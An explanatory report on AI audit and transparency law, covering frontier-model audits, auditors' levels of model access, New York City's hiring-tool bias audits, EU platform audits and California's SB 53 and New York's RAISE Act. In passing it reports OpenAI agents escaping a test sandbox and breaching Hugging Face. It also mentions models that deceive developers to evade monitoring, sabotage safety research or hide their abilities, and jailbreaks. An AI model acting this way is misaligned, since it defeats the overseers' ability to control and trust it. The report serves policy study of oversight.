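# Mandatory AI audits, transparency duties and research safe harbours: how the laws are designed and how far they have been enacted

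## What audits, transparency duties and research safe harbours are

AI developers know far more about their systems than regulators, customers or independent researchers do. Audits, transparency duties and research safe harbours are three legal ways to narrow that gap. An audit requirement obliges a developer to let a qualified outsider examine its systems, records or practices and report on them. A transparency duty obliges a developer to disclose information to the public or a government agency. A research safe harbour protects people who test AI systems in good faith from lawsuits, prosecution or the loss of their accounts.

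Much of the recent legislation concerns frontier models, which US legislators define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It mainly targets catastrophic risk, the risk that such a model materially contributes to mass casualties or very large property damage.

### What outsiders cannot see

Developers know which data they trained on, which safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, much of this remains undisclosed, partly for legitimate reasons such as intellectual property and security. Models that a company uses only in-house are even harder to check. When a product is released, regulators can learn about problems from users' complaints and outside research, even if the company doesn't disclose them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026)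 points out that regulators have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them.

The gap also exists within companies. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a published document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Even directors and senior managers may not know whether staff are following it, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

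Voluntary disclosure has not made AI developers transparent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) gave the average developer 40 out of 100 for openness, down from 58 a year earlier. The average depends on which companies and questions each edition includes, so the fall is only a rough measure of growing secrecy, but a score of 40 is still low.

### Three kinds of check

People use the word "audit" for different exercises. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that, before releasing any new model, it will test the model's ability to assist cyberattacks. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer ran the test and acted on the result as promised. In an adequacy assessment, the outsider judges whether the test would catch a dangerous model and whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. In a technical test, the outsider runs their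 own tests on the model.

A compliance audit checks whether a company keeps its promises, so a company with a weak framework can pass one every year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would therefore require large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit and the very largest to have the adequacy of their safeguards assessed as well. An independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government and hired by the developer, would make that assessment. The bill defines adequacy as mitigation good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to assess than compliance, since nobody has a settled method for weighing a small chance of mass death against economic gains.

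Technical tests have a different weakness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company, because danger also arises from poor security, internal use of models and bad decisions by managers. The paper therefore recommends that auditors verify specific claims and evaluate the whole organisation. It also proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how far an audit depends on trusting the company.

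### Levels of access

An auditor's findings depend heavily on what the developer lets the auditor see. The usual terms for access to the model, black-box, grey-box and white-box, come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses these terms and adds "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built and tested the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail what each kind of model access makes possible.

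| Access | What the auditor can use | What it helps to establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Inputs and outputs, sometimes the model's written reasoning | How the system behaves on the inputs tried | Behaviour on other inputs; hidden triggers planted in the model |
| Some internals (grey-box) | Probabilities behind each word, some internal signals, extra training on the auditor's data | More precise estimates of ability; abilities that safety training conceals | Flaws that only full access exposes |
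| Full internals (white-box) | All internal signals and full control over further training | Dangerous abilities that tests of outputs miss | How the company makes decisions |
| Company records and staff (outside-the-box) | Training data, internal test results, documents, interviews | Whether the company did what it promised; whether published results match internal ones | How the model behaves now, unless the auditor also tests it |

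*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for any audit, because they yield evidence about the system itself rather than about documents describing it. How much queries reveal depends on the version tested. A tester with the public product measures the model together with its guardrails. If the developer turns off the input and output filters and supplies a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that makes it refuse, the tester comes much closer to measuring what the model can do. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users at the end of 2025.

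Reviewers can learn who should approve a release from a company's organisation chart, and what the procedure is from its internal reports. Interviews may reveal whether anyone followed that procedure. Employees may censor themselves in interviews, but Homewood and colleagues also cite evidence that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers.

How much outside evaluators can find also depends on how long they have. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week. In that time, testers can run existing tests and find obvious flaws, but they can seldom design new tests or repeat failed ones.

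Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested when more access to a model helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how much of the target model each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to internals in estimating how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups. Access to internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. In detecting lies by four large language models, the first level of internal access brought most of the benefit, and deeper access did not reliably help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. Two of the three experiments used small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models, but the results give a reason to match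 access to the question under audit rather than always ask for more.

The conditions on access can matter as much as its depth. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, as Goyal and colleagues recount. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence for evaluators. They were worried about trade secrets, which are hard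 to accommodate because the information a company most wants to protect is sometimes what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

### Public and confidential disclosure

The two main kinds of transparency duty require developers to publish information or to report it confidentially to the government. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains both. Its engrossed text, which preceded the final version, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, covering, for example, its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Other information goes to the state in confidence, including summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally and reports of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes injury. The text exempts these filings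 from freedom-of-information requests.

Anyone can compare a public report with their own experience of the product, and a rival or a former employee can contradict it. But developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, and Brundage and colleagues note that public material rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. A confidential filing can include such details, but it is useful only if the agency employs people who can interpret it and is willing to act. The public cannot easily check either of these conditions.

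### Research safe harbours and liability shields

Independent researchers can test a released product without the company's invitation, but they usually need an account and must accept the company's terms of service to get one. Those terms often forbid behaviour that testing requires, such as trying to make a model produce dangerous content. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes cases in which companies suspended researchers' accounts without warning or appeal. Its proposal borrows the idea of good-faith research from computer security. Good-faith research is testing that is designed to avoid harm and whose results are used mainly to make systems safer.

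A legal safe harbour protects such researchers from lawsuits or prosecution, and a technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension. Either one alone is incomplete, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a project by closing an account, and a researcher with a working account could still face legal action. Companies can voluntarily provide some of this protection, but they can waive only their own legal claims and cannot bind prosecutors. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven major developers' policies and found that none offered comprehensive protection.

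Politicians and lawyers also use "safe harbour" for rules that protect companies, which are more clearly called "liability shields". One example is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill from the audit law despite the similar title. As introduced, it would free a developer from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, follow the protocol, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Unlike a research safe harbour, which lowers the legal risk of looking for flaws, a liability shield lowers the cost to a company when its model does harm, and can leave victims without compensation from the developer. Some proposals offer auditors a similar shield.

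### One claim under three kinds of scrutiny

To check a developer's claim that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons, people first need to know what counts as "useful", and legislators have chosen different meanings. In defining catastrophic risk, the Illinois General Assembly text refers to "expert-level assistance" with such a weapon, while the U.S. House of Representatives bill refers to "assistance that is not publicly available". A model that supplied one minor unpublished detail might meet the federal wording but not the Illinois one. Both texts exclude information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form.

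A reader of a published report learns that the company has made the claim, what testing it describes and how far outsiders took part. Under the Illinois text, a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is unlawful, unless the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. But the reader cannot tell whether the tests were demanding or whether the company left out worse results. Redaction is also easiest to justify in biology, where developers already withhold details of how they think an attacker might use a model, for fear of instructing one.

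An auditor with deep access could compare the internal test reports with the public summary and question the staff who decided what counted as dangerous. If the audit included technical tests, the auditor could try the helpful-only version with its filters off. This would help show whether the public product refuses a request because the model lacks the knowledge or because of a safeguard that could one day fail. An auditor hired just to check compliance would establish only that the company ran the tests its framework called for. No auditor could prove that the model will never help with a dangerous request, since testers can try only a sample of possible requests and a later update may change the answers. Much of the evidence would also stay confidential, so the public would have to rely on the auditor's account of it.

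An independent researcher working with the released product is best placed to prove the claim wrong. A single jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) may be enough if it produces working instructions that are hard to find elsewhere. Judging whether it does takes expertise in biology, and publishing the proof could be dangerous. A failed attempt establishes little, because the researcher cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard is blocking it, and has no access to models the company keeps in-house. Company policies would also stop some researchers from trying. According to Stanford HAI, such policies in early 2025 did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security.

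### Laws, bills, executive orders and voluntary codes

A bill is a proposal that becomes law only after the legislature passes it and it completes the remaining steps to enactment. The law then binds everyone it covers once it takes effect. An executive order is a president's or governor's instruction to government agencies under existing legal powers, and a successor can revoke it. A voluntary code applies only to companies that choose to follow it, although a government may write it or reward those that sign.

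Illinois's audit requirement became law when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is a bill that was introduced on 23 July 2026 and then sent to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The White House's AI security framework is voluntary. It was not public in September 2026, when more than two dozen organisations from the left and right were asking the administration to publish it (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

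## Earlier audit mandates: New York City's hiring law and the EU's platform law

Legislators made outside audits of algorithms compulsory before any law covered frontier models. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias. The largest online platforms in the EU published their first compulsory audits at the end of 2024. Companies have published enough reports under both laws for outsiders to check how well the audits work, though neither law concerns catastrophic risk.

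### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for a job or promotion. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer or agency must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and takes complaints from anyone about employers that neglect these duties, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

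The auditor has to calculate the share of people the tool selects (the selection rate) for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose a tool passes 40 of 200 women and 30 of 100 men. The selection rates are 20% for women and 30% for men, so the women's impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67.

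Many tools score candidates instead of passing or rejecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity higher up the scale. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median while members of one seldom get an interview.

US federal regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City’s AEDT Law* (2023) notes that employers need not take any specific action on the audit results. An employer with a ratio of 0.67 can therefore publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city's rules also leave much of the method open. *From Transparency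 to Accountability and Back* points out that auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### How employers could decide that the law did not apply

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. All three conditions concern what happens inside the company, so two employers could rent the same software and only the one that says it gives the score the most weight would need an audit. An employer that decides it isn't covered does not have to tell anyone, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the decision.

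*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) measured what employers did with this freedom. In October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The researchers drew the sample largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about low-paid work.

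The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have used it in ways the rules do not cover. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether there should have been one. Of the 26 employers that completed their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York City, so the law may have changed some behaviour without producing an audit.

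Employers that did commission an audit had a reason to keep it private. A low impact ratio on a public website could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fines. Of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market had ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published ratios are therefore probably higher than is typical of tools on the market.

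### What the published audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent more than a year looking for every audit published under the law and found 116, by 11 auditing firms, up to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the much more favourable figure from 2023, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

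In 83% of the audits, the employer also did not know the race or sex of some of the people the tool had assessed. The auditor left those people out of the calculation, which can change the result a lot. In the example above, suppose 50 more applicants had not stated their sex and all were women. If the tool had rejected all 50, the women's selection rate would be 40 of 250, or 16%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.53. If it had passed them all, the rate would be 90 of 250, or 36%, higher than the men's. Gerchick and colleagues applied the worst-case version of this calculation to audits that disclosed the number of missing people, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure dropped to 28%.

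Some audits contained little evidence about the employer that posted them. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from that employer. Auditors may also use test data when there is too little real data. One approach was to generate imaginary applicants' scores with a random-number function, which doesn't measure how the tool treats real people. Some vendors and employers still presented their audits as proof that their software was free of bias.

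A narrow audit can also miss bias when the data are complete. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) followed candidates through each stage at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, and found five disparities, including ratios of 0.79 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs. Comparing only registrations with hires would have suggested no significant problem, since women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. The paper argues that an audit of the New York kind would have cleared the system. This is slightly unfair, because New York's formula applies to whichever step the tool performs, so an audit of a shortlisting tool would look at shortlisting. However, New York allows well-paid and badly paid jobs to be pooled, which could still conceal the same gaps.

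### The Comptroller's audit and a tougher agency

Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then led DCWP, told a city council committee that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described the agency's approach as "education-first" and said it had not received a significant number of complaints.

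A shortage of complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law, because candidates rarely know which software assessed them or how much its score counted. Complaints could also fail to reach DCWP. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and had staff place test calls to the city's 311 helpline. 75% of the calls never reached the agency because operators misrouted them, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

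The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of the published audits of 32 companies. They found at least 17 potential problems, where DCWP had identified one case of non-compliance. DCWP had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations. In December 2025 the Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective". DCWP agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints, training for staff and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

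Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since increased the agency's budget and staff, and Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has become its commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, tells companies to expect more aggressive investigations and advises them to make an inventory of their hiring tools. It lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing, subscriptions and worker protection. More money and expertise would help with the weak reviews that the Comptroller criticised. They would not change the definition that lets an employer place itself outside the law, but the agency could use its subpoena power to test the employer's account.

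### Annual audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act governs how online services deal with illegal content, advertising and risks to society. Its strictest duties apply to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission decides which services qualify. Article 37 requires each qualifying service to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The company also chooses the auditor, but the Act forbids fees that depend on the result and limits how long a company can use the same auditor.

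The audit covers all the company's main obligations under the Act, not just a single statistic. The auditor must judge compliance to what *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes as "a reasonable level of assurance", a financial auditing term for high but not absolute confidence. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), the Commission's draft rules for these audits also borrowed accountants' categories of risk. For the duty to process users' reports of illegal content, for example, the auditor would consider how likely the platform is to mishandle reports given the nature of the service, how likely its internal controls are to miss the failure, and how likely the audit is to miss it as well.

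Auditors give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the Act as also requiring the auditor to recommend specific measures and a timetable for compliance if the opinion is not "positive". The company must then publish a reply setting out what it will do, and may justify not following a recommendation.

### What the first two rounds found

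The first round covered 19 platforms and search engines, and every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to Compact (2026). This sounds like near-universal failure, but companies and auditors describe the results quite differently. Google, in its reply to its second audit, emphasises that its auditor, EY, found five Google services compliant with 331 of 352 obligations, or 94%. KPMG (2026) compared the two rounds across the industry and reported "steady improvement":

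| Opinion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Both descriptions can be true because of how auditors reach an overall opinion. Under the Commission's rules, a negative conclusion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. Google's services had about 70 audited obligations each. A service with an independent 99% chance of meeting each of 70 obligations would still receive a negative opinion about half the time. The overall opinion therefore hardly distinguishes a platform with one minor lapse from one that neglects its most important duties. The percentages give a late transparency report the same weight as a failure to protect children. The detailed findings are more useful. For example, KPMG found that obligations on content moderation received the most negative opinions in the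 second round.

KPMG also has a stake in how people see these audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) records that KPMG audited TikTok in the first round, while EY audited Facebook and Instagram. The totals alone don't show whether negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% because platforms fixed problems, because auditors became more lenient or because some platforms found more lenient auditors.

### Who sets the standard and who picks the auditor

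Some obligations under the Act are easy to audit, such as publishing a report on time, but others require judgement. Platforms must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as harm to public health or elections, but the Act gives no figure for how much reduction is enough. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) drew attention to compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. Disclosing these benchmarks lets readers see what the auditor measured against. However, a platform that helps set its own benchmark can pass the audit by choosing an undemanding one, as an AI developer can by writing a weak safety framework.

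The most serious doubts about independence concern X, formerly Twitter. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than other platforms' auditors and reached unfavourable conclusions on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. X hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) argues that X changed its auditor instead of working to carry out the recommendations. Companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons such as cost, and the switch does not show that BDO was more lenient. But other auditors could see that X replaced FTI after a critical report, and the Act's independence rules did nothing to prevent that.

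The Commission can compensate for a weak audit because it can investigate companies itself and fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. An auditor's negative opinion brings no automatic penalty, so the effect of the audits depends heavily on whether the Commission acts on them. DSA Observatory questions how seriously the Commission takes the audits.

### Lessons on scope, standards and enforcement

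The EU handled scope better. Because the Commission designates the platforms, outsiders know which reports to expect, and Compact could identify Temu and the pornography site XNXX as the two services whose reports were missing from the second round. Nobody could compile a list of missing reports for New York. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any tool that gives candidates a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. They also propose a common repository for the reports, which would make missing and altered audits easier to spot.

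New York specified a formula but no pass mark, and the EU required auditors to judge whether platforms had met duties that sometimes had no agreed measure. Wright and colleagues suggest that New York could set a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. On its own, that might make matters worse, because an employer with a ratio of 0.6 would have even more reason to conclude that the law did not cover its software. A pass mark therefore needs a definition of scope that the employer cannot adjust.

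Enforcement also requires someone who can tell a good audit from a bad one. DCWP had the published reports but missed most of the problems that the Comptroller's staff later found. An EU regulator would need to spot poor work in individual reports, compare auditors from year to year, and ask why a platform had replaced a critical auditor.

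## California and New York: transparency laws for frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws turn a developer's safety promises into legal obligations, but neither requires the developer to hire an outsider to check that it keeps them.

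*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that early rules could entrench bad policy, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence about the results, and gives public bodies some means of checking that evidence. The statute covers disclosure in much more detail than checking.

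### Which companies and risks the laws cover

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In March 2026 she signed S.8828, which rewrote it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the rewrite aligned the law with California's. The two laws now share most of their wording.

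California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets the same compute and revenue thresholds.

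Most of the duties fall on large developers. A start-up whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 counts as a large developer from 1 January 2027. Until then, it has to publish basic facts about each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. However, the main penalty clause in each law applies only to large developers.

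Both laws define catastrophic risk by the size and cause of the harm. The harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Two million separate frauds of $1,000 each would cost $2 billion but might not qualify, because they might not count as a single incident.

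### What a large developer publishes

A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics. These include the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, how it reduces the danger, how it protects model weights from theft and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

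The developer must also comply with its framework, but it chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. This rewards vague drafting, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise to "consider appropriate testing" than a promise to run a particular test before each release. New York, unlike California, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, which may give the state slightly more grounds to reject an empty framework.

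Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must list the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a model.

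Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Neither law sets up a routine review of the redactions.

A model used only in-house needs no transparency report. Instead, large developers send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The two laws differ mainly in the following ways.

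| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule the state agrees to |
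| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement at least every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
| New reporting duties | Legislature must amend the law | Office can add them by regulation |
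| Whistleblower protection in the law | Yes | No |

### Which incidents they report

Both laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

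Neither law would require a developer to report that spies had copied a model's weights if nobody was hurt. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

An ordinary report has to include only the date of the event, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws. SB 53 gives California's agency no power to demand the logs behind a report, though New York's office could require follow-up information by regulation.

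### Who enforces the laws

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, which apply when a large developer fails to publish or report, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as large. The EU's maximum fine for a large platform, 6% of turnover, would be $30 million for the same company. A penalty under either state law would probably matter to a leading developer mainly because of the publicity.

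New York's registration system is useful because it lets outsiders see which large developers accept that the law covers them. The new office will publish a list of those that have filed disclosure statements. New York City's hiring law never provided such a list. A large developer that operates without filing risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. California has no equivalent system, but by 1 January 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update its law's definitions, and the department must consider whether outsiders could verify who falls within them.

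### Whistleblowers

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

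SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. A sales engineer who discovered that colleagues had falsified a safety report could still use California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact. But that law mainly covers legal violations, so it would be less help to an engineer reporting a danger that broke no rule.

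### How the audit requirements disappeared

State senator Scott Wiener's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, would have required leading developers to undergo annual third-party audits of their safety practices and to have a way to shut their models down, according to Mission Local. Eight of California's members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

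The governor argued that the bill would impose strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone used it in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He also warned that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Both objections are about which models the bill covered, so neither is a reason for its successor, SB 53, to do without audits. SB 53 also still uses a threshold based on computing power.

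Newsom then convened a working group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025 to follow its recommendations, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill a "light-touch approach" that made developers explain their safety measures without prescribing any standard. Legislators later widened the law by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths to 50, and moved incident reporting from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services. An earlier draft let the Attorney General revise the definitions by regulation, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that under the final version the Department of Technology makes recommendations instead.

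SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, does not require audits. The published explanations are mostly political. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with the governor on a bill "that he would sign". In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by technology companies.

Early drafts of New York's RAISE Act also included third-party audits and whistleblower protection, but the final law has neither, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms. In her signing memorandum, Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her objection is a reason to prefer California's more detailed text, but not a reason to reject audits.

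Both laws require developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess risks and safeguards, though a developer could apparently comply by stating that it uses none. Illinois has since adopted largely the same rules and added an audit requirement.

California has also begun to regulate auditors. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029 and will bar unregistered people from doing the audits it covers. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both laws because separate Californian rules could make regulation more fragmented. The laws could make qualified auditors easier to find, but SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire one.

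### SB 53 in its first year

The major developers were publishing safety frameworks before SB 53, as the legislature acknowledged in the Act. The law's immediate effect was therefore to make these frameworks enforceable and standardise some of their contents. There is little official evidence yet of how well this works. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of incidents, without company names, starting in January 2027. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

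According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes the new framework and a justification on time. From then on, the company has to meet only the lower standard.

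In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early accusation that a company had broken the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the framework called for protection against such a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put this protection in place.

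OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the model's safety report. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune.

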